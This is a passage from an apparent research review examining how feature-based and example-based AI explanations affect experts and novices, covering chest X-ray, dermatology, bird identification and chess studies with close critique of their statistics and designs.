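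Across all the X-rays, physicians shown boxes were right 75.7% of the time and those shown typical cases 70.7%. The advice itself was right 75% of the time, so physicians did about as well as the supposed AI with boxes and worse than it with typical cases. Because every group got an explanation, we can't tell whether boxes helped, typical cases hindered, or both.

Much of the advantage of the boxes came from two patients. One had a broken rib, which 64% of physicians with boxes diagnosed correctly after correct advice, compared with 46% of those with a typical case. The other had a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, which 97% diagnosed correctly with boxes and 80% with a typical case. Without these two patients, the gap between the two forms of explanation shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 3.7. With either form, 97% of physicians correctly diagnosed a large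 collapsed lung on the right side.

This pattern makes sense for the rib fracture. A fracture can be a faint line in one of 24 ribs, and a box shows the physician which rib to inspect. An image of another patient's broken rib shows what a fracture looks like, which most physicians know, but not where to find this one. If that is why boxes worked better, their advantage may be limited to tasks where the hard part is finding something small, rather than weighing up what is already in plain view.

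### Whether radiologists needed a different form

The ChestAId results differed between radiologists and other physicians, and the difference depended on the AI's stated confidence. For correct advice, the researchers reported the comparison as differences in log odds. The figures below are those differences converted to odds ratios, meaning the odds of a correct diagnosis with boxes divided by the odds with a typical case. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two forms were equally good, while a ratio of 3 would mean that a physician who was 85% accurate with a typical case would be about 94% accurate with boxes.

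| | AI confidence of 65–79% | AI confidence of 80–94% |
|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine and emergency physicians | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Radiologists | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Boxes were significantly better for non-radiologists only when the AI was confident, and for radiologists only when it wasn't. The researchers directly tested the three-way interaction between explanation type, physician group and AI confidence, and it remained narrowly significant after they corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.04).

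All four ratios are above 1, so they favor boxes over the typical case for both groups at both levels of confidence. There was no crossover like the one in Quizbowl. When the two levels of confidence are averaged on the log-odds scale, the ratio is 2.3 for both groups. Based on these figures, a hospital would have no reason to give radiologists one form of explanation and emergency physicians the other.

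The researchers think that boxes shown with high confidence may have been especially persuasive to non-radiologists, while radiologists may have been especially sceptical of typical cases shown with low confidence. Another explanation is possible because the radiologists who prepared the tool also varied the boxes and cases to make it realistic. They used tight boxes and textbook examples for high-confidence advice, and looser boxes and subtle examples for low-confidence advice. A radiologist can probably find the abnormality inside a loose box, while an emergency physician may need a tight one. The experiment can't separate the effect of the stated confidence from the effect of how the boxes were drawn.

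The study's participants also had less expertise than the word "radiologist" suggests. Of the 220 participants, 166 were residents, meaning doctors still in specialist training, and the median time in practice was three years. Professional titles can be a poor guide to skill this early in a career. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), qualified radiographers were not significantly more accurate than students, and the researchers suspected that the newly qualified ones performed much like final-year students. Comparing emergency physicians with radiologists who had twenty years of experience might have produced different results.

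### Quick agreement

Physicians who were shown boxes spent about 17% less time on the advice. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure they called "simple trust", which is high when someone quickly adopts the AI's diagnosis and strongly negative when someone quickly chooses a different one. Boxes raised simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification and warn that it could increase overreliance.

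The warning is reasonable, but the measure doesn't prove it. A box on an already open image takes less time to examine than a second X-ray, so a physician who checked the marked area carefully before agreeing could still finish sooner than one who compared two X-rays. If boxes had made physicians much less critical, accuracy with wrong advice should have been visibly lower with boxes than with typical cases, but the difference was 2.5 points. Physicians looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice but did not record a first diagnosis, so nobody knows how many changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

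The form of explanation had no detectable effect on how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. They did find correct advice more useful than incorrect advice, especially the radiologists. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than incorrect advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.39 points higher. Radiologists were evidently better at sensing when the advice was wrong, whichever explanation they had.

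### Heatmaps for radiologists and factory workers

In both of these experiments, radiologists drew the explanations by hand. A model's own explanations may be much less tidy. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps from working AI systems. These heatmaps colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the AI's output. The participants were 113 US radiologists looking for lung lesions and 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland looking for faulty circuit boards. Both groups had about 13 years of experience on average. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and a random half also saw a heatmap. The two main experiments therefore tested only one form of explanation, and only on experts.

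Most of the images were normal, so a person could have achieved high ordinary accuracy by calling every image normal. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on normal images and the accuracy on abnormal ones.

| | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
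| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Lesions or defects found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right AI output followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI output overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Experts in both fields did better with heatmaps, without taking longer. This is good evidence that feature-based explanations can help experts as well as beginners.

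The radiologists and the factory workers improved in different ways. The factory workers followed right outputs and overruled wrong ones more often, which is what an explanation is supposed to achieve. The radiologists found exactly as many lesions with heatmaps as without. Their whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms on healthy chests, where their accuracy rose from about 68% to 77%. They overruled wrong outputs somewhat less often when they had heatmaps.

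The figures for wrong outputs are weak evidence, though. The accuracies that Senoner and colleagues report imply that each AI system was wrong on only five images, out of 50 X-rays in one experiment and 200 circuit boards in the other. The contrast between radiologists and factory workers could be due to the particular ten images involved. A heatmap over an intact component is also easier to dismiss than one over a shadow on a lung, because a worker can compare the circuit board with its correct design and tell at once that the AI is wrong.

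Senoner and colleagues then repeated the circuit-board task in a separate experiment with online workers who had no experience of it. Heatmaps seem to have helped these novices about as much as the factory workers, at least in a task where someone who has never seen a circuit board can spot a missing part. Balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points for novices and 7.7 for factory workers, and the share of defects found rose by 11.3 and 11.0 points. The researchers had expected novices to make less use of explanations because they lack the knowledge to check them. They describe the effect on balanced accuracy as slightly smaller for novices, but the 1.4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

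### Years of experience among dermatologists

Some reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images, include people at every stage of a career. In the best recent one, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified photographs. The dermatologists first worked with the AI's diagnosis alone. They later saw the same photographs with a feature-based explanation, which named the visual sign behind the diagnosis and marked where it appeared. The study also recorded how experienced each dermatologist was.

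Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or less than half an extra correct answer per dermatologist. While 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse. Everyone had the explanations in the second round, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the photographs a second time. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few medical images, but some dermatologists may also have paid more attention in one round than in the other.

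The improvement had almost no correlation with experience (−0.08, among the 61 dermatologists in that analysis). An earlier study by the same research group had found that more experienced dermatologists gained more from explanations. Chanda and colleagues think the results may conflict because the two studies measured experience differently. The earlier study asked how often participants used a dermatoscope, the instrument that produces these magnified images, and whether they did research with it. The later one asked how many years they had practised. A dermatologist who has practised for twenty years but rarely uses a dermatoscope would count as an expert only by the second measure. If the effect of explanations depends on skill at this particular task, measuring years in practice could easily miss it.

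Chanda and colleagues also tracked where the dermatologists looked. More experienced dermatologists fixated on fewer points, both when they saw only the AI's diagnosis (a correlation of −0.44) and when they also saw explanations (−0.31). This difference in how they inspected the images did not lead to a different benefit.

### Similar cases, and the trouble with comparing studies

The typical case in the ChestAId experiment is a rather weak version of an example-based explanation because it always illustrated the diagnosis that the AI had proposed. When the advice was wrong, the physician saw a clear picture of the wrong disease and had nothing to compare it with. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) tried a more demanding system, which retrieved similar past cases for each of two possible diagnoses. It recommended neither diagnosis and left the clinician to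 judge which set the new patient resembled more. They call this "frictional" AI because it is meant to make people stop and think.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, that accuracy among 16 readers rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and that specialists gained the most. The Quizbowl result would predict the reverse, since novices there did best with examples. The reason may be that telling which of two groups of X-rays a new one belongs with takes a specialist's skill, whereas a Quizbowl passage often gave the answer away. But 16 readers are very few for comparing subgroups, and the study didn't test a feature-based alternative. It also gave readers no AI advice in the usual sense, so it can't show whether similar cases help people decide when to follow such advice.

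This experiment and the arrows experiment differed in several ways, any of which could have produced the contrast between their results. One gave physicians a diagnosis that was always right, and the other gave them no diagnosis. The images, readers and baselines were also different. The two results together therefore don't show that specialists need examples while other physicians need features.

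Most clinical studies have the same problem, because they test one form of explanation at a time. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 used heatmaps or other feature-based explanations, and 11 used example-based ones. Few directly compared types of explanation in the same clinical setting. The median study had 10 clinicians, and only eight of the 51 had a low risk of bias.

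Many study designs cannot isolate the effect of the explanation. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025), six radiologists of different seniority read ultrasound images with and without an AI system that gave both a diagnosis and heatmaps, so any change in their scores combines the effects of the two. When juniors improve more than seniors in such a study, the most likely reason is that the AI's diagnoses were better than the juniors' own.

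A study of a single form of explanation can still answer the narrower question of whether experts and novices gain different amounts from it. For feature-based explanations, the results so far are inconsistent and mostly compatible with no difference. It is also unclear whether clinicians gain at all. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) counted 13 studies of explanations and clinical performance, of which five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline.

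Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations look more promising than heatmaps for clinical decisions, which seems to contradict the ChestAId result. Part of their evidence against heatmaps is solid. In one study they describe, AI advice raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy at grading brain tumours from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Their evidence for examples is weaker. The largest study had 118 participants who were not medical experts, and the advantages that the review lists for examples were in outcomes such as trust and satisfaction. That study also used counterfactuals, which are copies of the patient's own image altered by software just enough to change the AI's diagnosis. They show what would have to be different in this patient, which a picture of another patient cannot do. Example-based explanations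 differ greatly in what the clinician has to do with them, and the ChestAId experiment is evidence against only one kind.

Researchers have started to study how expertise affects clinicians' use of systems that let them weigh alternatives, but only on a very small scale. In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025) gave 11 physicians and 10 medical students two simulated systems for diagnosing and treating broken forearms in children. The first recommended a diagnosis and treatment and highlighted the factors behind them. The second let users propose their own hypotheses and gave feedback on each. The experiment varied expertise and how much of the decision the system made, but the explanations also differed between the systems. De Vries and colleagues suggest that only the students relied too much on the second system. However, the difference between the groups on cases with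 wrong output was not significant (p = 0.21), and neither was any other difference they tested.

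## Bird identification with correct and incorrect explanations

In the ChestAId experiment, the box or typical case always supported the diagnosis beside it, even when that diagnosis was wrong. Most researchers set up their explanations this way, which leaves open whether people who follow advice more often when it comes with an explanation have checked the explanation or just feel reassured that there is one. Researchers can test this by showing people explanations that don't fit the advice. If the mismatch is visible and people's decisions stay the same, they probably weren't checking.

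Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied 136 people who identified birds from photographs. The study varied participants' expertise, the form of the explanation and whether the explanation was correct.

### Sorting the birders

The researchers recruited participants through birding and conservation groups and a paid-study website. Everyone first took a test with six photographs, three of common birds, such as a Herring Gull, and three of harder ones, such as a female Hooded Warbler, which looks quite unlike the male. A clustering algorithm divided people by score into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. The test measures task expertise better than a job title does, and it doesn't reuse answers from the main experiment.

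Each person then identified twelve birds. They gave a first answer without help, clicked a button to reveal the AI advice and its explanation, and gave a final answer. About half the participants saw a one-sentence description of the bird that mentioned features such as a yellow belly, a striped breast and a grey head. The others saw an example-based explanation, which consisted of the three training photographs that the model represented most similarly to the one being identified, shown without species names.

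### One warbler, four cases

Morrison and colleagues call an explanation correct if it fits the species that the AI named, even if the AI named the wrong one. Suppose the photograph shows a Tennessee Warbler:

| AI advice | Example photographs | Advice | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Warbler | Three Tennessee Warblers | Right | Correct |
| Tennessee Warbler | A Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart | Right | Incorrect |
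| Orange-crowned Warbler | Three Orange-crowned Warblers | Wrong | Correct |
| Orange-crowned Warbler | Three Tennessee Warblers | Wrong | Incorrect |

The last row is a real case from the study. The three birds in the second row appeared with a Nashville Warbler in the study, and the other two rows are invented to complete the set. Each participant saw three birds of each kind, so the AI was right half the time.

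The word "correct" is misleading when the advice is wrong. In the third row, the correct explanation is persuasive evidence for the wrong bird, and in the fourth, the incorrect explanation shows the right bird. The latter may have happened often. When both advice and explanation were wrong, the three photographs seem to have shown a mixture of species in only 40% of cases. In the rest, they must all have shown a single species other than the one the AI named, which could well have been the right one. From here on, "matching" and "mismatched" describe whether an explanation fits the advice.

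A mismatched description contained a factual error instead. One gave a Cerulean Warbler a grey head, which the species doesn't have.

### Checking or reassurance

The next table shows how a matching explanation changed people's reliance compared with a mismatched one. The middle column covers people whose first answer was wrong, and the last column covers those whose first answer was right.

| | Advice right: switched to it | Advice wrong: kept own right answer |
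|---|---|---|
| Experts, examples | +16 points (p = 0.10) | −28 points (p < 0.01) |
| Non-experts, examples | +26 points (p = 0.01) | about 0 |
| Experts, descriptions | about 6 points | +9 points (p = 0.41) |
| Non-experts, descriptions | +3 points (p = 0.68) | about 5 points |

The entries without a p-value follow from a combined score that Morrison and colleagues report, which gives their approximate size but not their direction.

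In the clearest result, experts who were right at first and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 57% of the time when the photographs didn't match the advice, but only 29% of the time when they did. Both sets of cases included an explanation, so the experts must have been responding to what the photographs showed.

The experts weren't necessarily good at checking, though. Three photographs of the same wrong species led them to abandon a right answer 71% of the time. Morrison and colleagues favour the explanation that experts took agreement among the photographs as a sign that the AI was reliable. The mismatched photographs may also have helped by showing the right bird, which would confirm an expert's first answer without the expert having to doubt the AI.

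Non-experts also responded to the photographs, at least when the advice was correct. Someone who can't name a Painted Bunting can still see that it looks very different from a small, plain warbler.

The descriptions made no detectable difference to either group. People may have ignored them, or they may have read them carefully and found nothing wrong. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that many descriptions were vague enough to fit several species. Unless people can notice a mismatch, their responses to mismatched descriptions can't show whether they checked the descriptions.

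The comparison is also flawed because the birds differed as well as the explanations. The researchers selected matching and mismatched explanations that the software had already produced, ten examples for each of the four cases in each form, instead of changing the explanation for the same photograph. If the birds with mismatched photographs were easier to recognise with confidence, experts would have kept more of their right answers for that reason.

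*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises two further objections. Explanations can be partly right, so dividing them into correct and incorrect is crude, and a change in people's accuracy may reflect a change in trust rather than in understanding. In the paper's experiment, 200 people learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs, using highlights that overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that mattered. Predictions were less accurate at 70% than at 100%, but accuracy did not fall further at 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. People's ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. The experiment varied neither expertise nor the form of explanation, but its results suggest that people may tolerate small errors in an explanation.

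### Accuracy with the AI

| | First answer | Final answer | Final answer, matching explanation | Final answer, mismatched explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, descriptions | 48.2% | 56.9% | above 50% | above 50% |
| Experts, examples | 45.8% | 55.4% | above 50% | above 50% |
| Non-experts, descriptions | 6.3% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Non-experts, examples | 8.3% | 43.0% | 49.3% | 36.7% |

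With both example-based and feature-based explanations, experts working with the AI did better than either did alone. Non-experts came close to the AI's accuracy, mostly by adopting its answers. With example-based explanations, non-experts lost nearly 13 points when the explanation didn't match.

The experts' success depends on the researchers having chosen photographs on which the AI was right only 50% of the time. The model was right on 86% of the photographs they chose from (1,609 of 1,864), so with a typical mix, experts would have to beat 86% instead. The experts' improvement also can't be attributed to the explanations, because nobody received the AI advice without one.

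### Whether the groups were large enough

The result for experts given wrong advice and examples is reasonably secure statistically. The 42 experts who saw examples gave 231 correct first answers, or about 58 for each of the four cases if evenly spread. At that sample size, a gap of 28 points is around three standard errors.

The 28 non-experts who saw descriptions gave 21 right first answers in total, and the 25 who saw examples gave 25. Spread over four cases, that leaves five or six right answers in each. Any test of whether non-experts keep a right answer against wrong advice depends on those few decisions, so a result of "no difference" is almost no evidence that there isn't one. One regression for the descriptions has coefficients with standard errors of 592, on a scale where an effect of 3 is already large. Standard errors that large usually mean that one of the two outcomes never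 occurred in one of the groups.

The regressions also seem to include the wrong cases. Morrison and colleagues define self-reliance over cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Their coefficients imply that non-experts with mismatched examples kept a right answer about 3% of the time, and the standard error implies roughly 70 cases, but this group had only 25 right first answers in the whole experiment. The regression therefore appears to include cases where the first answer was wrong. If so, the finding that experts kept right answers more often partly reflects that they had more right answers to begin with.

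A similar doubt applies to the main claim about expertise, that a matching explanation helped non-experts accept correct advice more than it helped experts. The interaction was significant for examples (p = 0.03) and borderline for descriptions (p = 0.05). But non-experts started out wrong on nearly every bird, so they had many more chances to switch to the right answer. For examples, the simple averages show an effect of 26 points for non-experts and 16 for experts. That 10-point difference has a standard error of about 14 points, judging by the reported p-values.

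### "Definitely" and "might be"

Morrison and colleagues also varied how assertive the explanations were. Some used words such as "definitely" or "clearly", some used "might be" or "appears to be", and the rest used neither. The wording had no detectable effect on reliance, whether people saw descriptions or examples and whether the advice was right or wrong. After an earlier experiment with radiologists reading mammograms, its researchers had recommended matching the tone of explanations to the user's expertise.

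Each person saw only one bird for each combination of wording and case, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so it carried no information. When asked their preference, 31 of the 136 participants wanted the tone to reflect the AI's confidence, and only ten wanted it to suit their own confidence or knowledge.

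### The same 136 people, analysed again

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), published in *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*, is a second analysis of the experiment in the 2024 paper, not a replication. It describes 136 birders, 83 experts and 53 non-experts. They are the same participants, as the test averages, occupations, group sizes and final accuracies are identical in both papers. The 2025 article's reference list omits the earlier paper, so readers could mistake it for independent evidence.

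The new analysis found an interaction between explanation type and expertise (p = 0.04). Experts were more likely to switch to correct advice when given examples, and non-experts when given descriptions. This crossover runs in the opposite direction to the one in Quizbowl, where evidence was the best single aid for novices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that examples made the task harder for non-experts, who now had four birds to identify instead of one. The example photographs also lacked species names, so they gave novices much less information than Quizbowl's retrieved passages, which often contained the answer. This may explain the contrast between the two studies.

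However, the evidence for the crossover is weak. Spitzer and colleagues tested 18 interactions across three outcomes, and chance alone would produce about one with a p-value below 0.05. They found no interaction between explanation form and expertise in how often people kept right answers or in final accuracy. Both groups were slightly more accurate with descriptions, by 1.5 points for experts and 2.8 for non-experts, though either difference could easily be due to chance.

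It is also doubtful that the experiment compared examples with feature-based explanations. The descriptions name features of a bird but don't show which ones counted towards the model's output, so they are closer to rationales. The two forms also differ in medium, in how much information they give and in what makes them wrong. Both papers include a warning against comparing them directly. The experiment assigned the forms at random, so it can show which of these two displays worked better, but not whether examples are better than features in general.

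Spitzer and colleagues also looked at cognitive style, or whether people say they think more easily in words or in pictures. Participants rated themselves on ten statements for each style, and the researchers split them into groups at the median. People with a less verbal style did relatively better with examples, and those with a more verbal style with descriptions (p = 0.044). Cognitive style is a plausible alternative to expertise as a basis for giving people different explanations, but the groups are tiny. People with only a verbal style reached 63.5% with matching descriptions, which is consistent with a group of 16. The article gives 60.7% for the experts among them and 50% for the non-experts, which can't average 63.5%. If 60.7% is a misprint for 69.7%, the figures fit 11 experts and five non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether cognitive styles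 are a sound concept.

### Heatmaps and examples for the same birds

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares explanation forms more cleanly. It randomly assigned 274 students and online workers to AI advice with no explanation, a SHAP heatmap, two similar photographs, or both. The AI was right on seven of twelve birds. The researchers did not recruit experts, and they gave everyone a reference picture of each species.

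| | No explanation | Features | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, switched to right advice | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Right at first, kept answer against wrong advice | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Final accuracy | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |

Examples made people more willing to change their minds, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. People who saw examples, with or without a heatmap, accepted correct advice significantly more often than those who saw only a heatmap. They also gave up correct answers significantly more often than those who saw no explanation. Final accuracy was no better with any explanation than without one.

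Casolin and colleagues then divided people by whether their first answers were at least as accurate as the AI. Only the more accurate group showed the difference between examples and heatmaps, and only at a lenient 90% confidence level. This resembles Morrison and colleagues' finding that matching photographs could lead experts to abandon right answers. But Casolin and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two groups differed. They also sorted people by the same twelve first answers they used to measure reliance, so some of the "high-ability" group were probably lucky. And because everyone had reference pictures, a high score may reflect patience in comparing photographs more than knowledge of birds.

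## Chess players given reasons or example positions

The bird researchers had to estimate expertise from a handful of photographs. Chess players usually have a rating based on their results in many earlier games, which is a better measure, but researchers who have tested explanations on chess players have made little use of ratings. One team studied how expertise affects trust in AI advice. Two others gave reasons to ordinary players, and a fourth gave example positions to grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

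### Why researchers use chess

Most chess organisations use some form of the Elo system, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. Researchers who recruit players rated 1,400 and 1,800 therefore know how far apart the two groups are in playing strength.

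Chess engines, the programs that search for the best move, can grade every move a player makes. They usually score a position in pawns. If the best move would leave White 1.2 pawns ahead and the move White chose leaves White 0.8 pawns behind, White's move was 2 pawns worse than the best one. One game can provide dozens of graded decisions, whereas each physician in the arrows experiment made six.

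Explanations are also easier to check in chess than in most fields. If a move works because a knight attacks the king and a rook at once, an explanation that highlights a distant pawn is wrong. *Check Mate* (2022) uses this to test XAI methods and provides 30 million positions paired with "near ground-truth" explanations.

The drawback is that engines have played better than any human for more than twenty years. A player who gets a top engine's advice does best by always following it, so complementary performance isn't possible. Researchers can weaken the advice, or remove it and test what players have learned from it. Three of the four teams did the second, so their results concern learning, not the quality of decisions made with advice on the screen.

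### Expertise and trust

Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, built an AI system that gave advice, observed how people used it in an online experiment, and surveyed them about their trust. They don't name the task in their abstract, but they cite a rating list for chess engines, a commercial chess program and a psychometric analysis of chess expertise, so the task was very probably chess. The abstract also omits the number of participants, the measure of expertise, the form of the explanations and the size of the effects, so we can't judge from it whether these experts would have responded differently to examples.

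The main finding was that people with more expertise trusted the system less. Bayer and colleagues conclude that explanations are vital for experts but may be overrated for people with little expertise.

Experts could trust a system less than novices do and still respond to explanations in the same way. To show that explanations affect the two groups differently, a study needs to find an interaction, in which explanations change experts' trust more than novices'. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) summarise the experiment and report that explanations increased trust among experts but not among non-experts. They suggest that experts combine an explanation with what they already know, and that it means little to people without that knowledge. A strong player who reads that a move "weakens the dark squares" can picture the consequences, but a beginner may not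 know why the colour of a square would matter.

Even so, calling explanations "overrated" is justified only if their purpose is to raise trust. Suppose a beginner follows 80% of an adviser's good moves and 80% of its bad ones, and an explanation changes these figures to 90% and 70%. The beginner might report the same trust as before, even though the explanation helped them follow more good moves and fewer bad ones. For experts, lower trust could be a mistake or good judgment, depending on how well the system played.

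### Turning an engine's evaluation into words

In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) asked whether beginners can learn from a chess engine's reasons. They used Stockfish, an open-source engine that at the time evaluated positions by combining more than 100 named factors. These included mobility, which is the number of legal moves available, and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop from reaching the far side of the board and becoming queens.

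Their software produced a rationale in five steps:

1. It took the engine's recommended move and split the evaluation behind it into separate factors with their weights.
2. It put the factors on a common scale by subtracting each factor's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both of which the researchers had estimated from 120 random positions.
3. In one version, it added three facts that the evaluation lacked: whether the move captured a piece, gave check (attacked the king), or led to checkmate, which wins the game. The researchers gave these facts more weight than the engine's own factors.
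4. It sorted the factors by weight and kept the top few.
5. It turned each of these into a scripted sentence, with positive wording if the factor helped the player and negative wording if it hurt.

The second step can change which reason comes first. In an invented example, mobility has a raw value of 1.5, an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it scores (1.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 2. Passed pawns have a lower raw value, 0.7, but their average is 0.1 and their standard deviation is 0.2, so they score 3 and the player would read about them first.

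The software also ranked the player's intended move against every other legal move. If the move was in the bottom third, the player saw a warning that explained what was wrong with it.

These rationales are close to feature-based explanations, because they list the factors that counted for or against a move. But they could leave out the engine's real reason for choosing it. Stockfish chooses moves by looking ahead through many possible continuations, and it detects checkmate during that search, but checkmate was not one of the factors in its evaluation. If a move forced checkmate in three, a rationale built only from the evaluation might give increased mobility as the reason for the move. The facts added in the third step partly filled this gap.

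Stockfish has since replaced its hand-written formula with a neural network, which has no list of named factors to sort. Researchers who want a feature-based explanation of a modern engine can instead remove pieces from the board, record how the evaluation changes, and use SHAP to estimate how much each piece contributes to the evaluation.

### Three days of endgames

Das and Chernova recruited 68 online workers who could pass a short test on the rules of chess. They removed eight who missed a day or won every game, which left 60 non-expert players. The experiment varied the guidance that players received but not their expertise, and it included no examples. Each player had one of four kinds of guidance:

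- none
- a hint that highlighted the best move in colour
- the same hint with a rationale based only on the engine's evaluation
- the same hint with a rationale that could also draw on the added facts about captures, checks and checkmate.

This design is more informative than most because players in the second condition got hints, which gave them the AI's advice without an explanation. Comparing them with players who got explanations shows what the explanations added.

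On each of three consecutive days, every player played nine short endgames (positions with few pieces left). The first three were tests without guidance, the next three came with guidance, and the last three were tests again. Players played White against Stockfish, a chess engine, from positions where perfect play would win in fewer than five moves, and had at most ten moves to win. Games lasted six moves on average, so a player with hints saw about 18 recommendations a day.

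Das and Chernova counted only the test games. They point out that Feng and Boyd-Graber always measured Quizbowl players with the aids on screen, which can't show whether using the aids improves later play without them.

The researchers measured players' win percentage and the average rank of their moves. Win percentage counted a draw or an unfinished game as half a win, so two wins, one draw, one unfinished game and two losses would score 3/6, or 50%. They ranked each move among all the legal moves available, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, so the third-best of 21 legal moves would score 90.

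| Comparison | Win percentage | Rank of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hints against no guidance | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Engine-only rationales against no guidance | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Engine-only rationales against hints | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Rationales with added facts against no guidance | Better | Better |
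| Rationales with added facts against hints | Better | No significant difference |
| Rationales with added facts against engine-only rationales | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Only the rationales with added facts led to better results than playing without guidance. With them, players won more often than with plain hints, but did not choose significantly better moves on average. Players who repeatedly read that checkmate was close may have learned to look for it. In a position that can be won in a few moves, finding the checkmate decides the game, even if the player's other moves are no better than before.

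Das and Chernova infer that a rationale must give a complete picture of the task. Their data don't establish this, though the idea is reasonable, especially since every test position was a quick win and the engine-only rationales could not mention checkmate. The direct test, in the last row of the table, found no significant difference between the two kinds of rationale. If the 60 players were evenly divided, each condition had 15, and a comparison between two groups of that size will usually miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation.

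Removing people who won every game may also have hidden some of the benefit, because a player who learned quickly from a good rationale could have won them all and been mistaken for an expert.

On the first day, the four groups played about equally well, but players whose rationales included the added facts were already significantly more likely to believe they had improved than players given hints or no guidance. Differences in play emerged on the second and third days.

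### Forks, pins and empty reasons

A stated reason for a recommended move might help because of its content, or because any sentence beside the move makes people pay more attention. To separate these possibilities, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*) included a group that read empty explanations, as they did in their retirement-benefits experiment.

Online workers read a page about two basic chess tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two enemy pieces at once. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. The workers then did up to ten practice puzzles, followed by five test puzzles without help. Each puzzle had one correct sequence of two moves. After a mistake in practice, all participants saw the recommended move. One group saw nothing else. A second also read an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous,"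 and a third also read a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests what a good explanation could achieve rather than what AI systems can currently generate. They varied the quality of the explanations but not the players' expertise.

The researchers scored each attempt as 1/√(moves × seconds), so players scored higher if they solved a puzzle quickly and with few wrong moves. A player who made only the two correct moves and took 30 seconds would score 1/√60, or 0.129.

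| | Practice | Test | Time for a two-move solution with the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 | 41 seconds |
| Empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 | 48 seconds |
| Useful explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 | 30 seconds |

People who had read useful explanations did significantly better on the test than those who had read empty ones (p = 0.024). They also did better than people who had read no explanations, but that difference fell just short of significance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the content of an explanation matters than that explanations help.

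One reason for caution is that the group given empty explanations did significantly better in practice than the group given none, even though "This move is the most advantageous" contains nothing that could help with the next puzzle. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the empty explanations gave people confidence, which did not help them once they were on their own. The groups may also have differed by chance.

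The scoring formula adds to the difficulty because a hasty guesser can match a careful player. Someone who needs four moves but takes only 15 seconds also scores 0.129. Guessing seems to have been common. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people did not finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. They kept between 55% and 57% of the attempts in each group, so the filter probably didn't favour any group. But it removed many of the people who had learned least, and the remaining 208 attempts came from only 70 people. If the significance tests treated those attempts as independent, as they seem to have done, the p-values are too small.

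Participants were no more satisfied with useful explanations than with empty ones or none, and they didn't rate the useful ones as better at explaining.

Shymanski and colleagues asked people whether they were beginners, intermediate players or experts, but found no evidence that the answers were related to performance. A chess rating would have been far more informative, and without one they could only speculate about the effect of expertise. They suggest that a highly skilled player would find the reason for a move obvious from the move itself, and so would gain nothing from an explanation, while some recommendations might be too complex to explain to an unskilled player.

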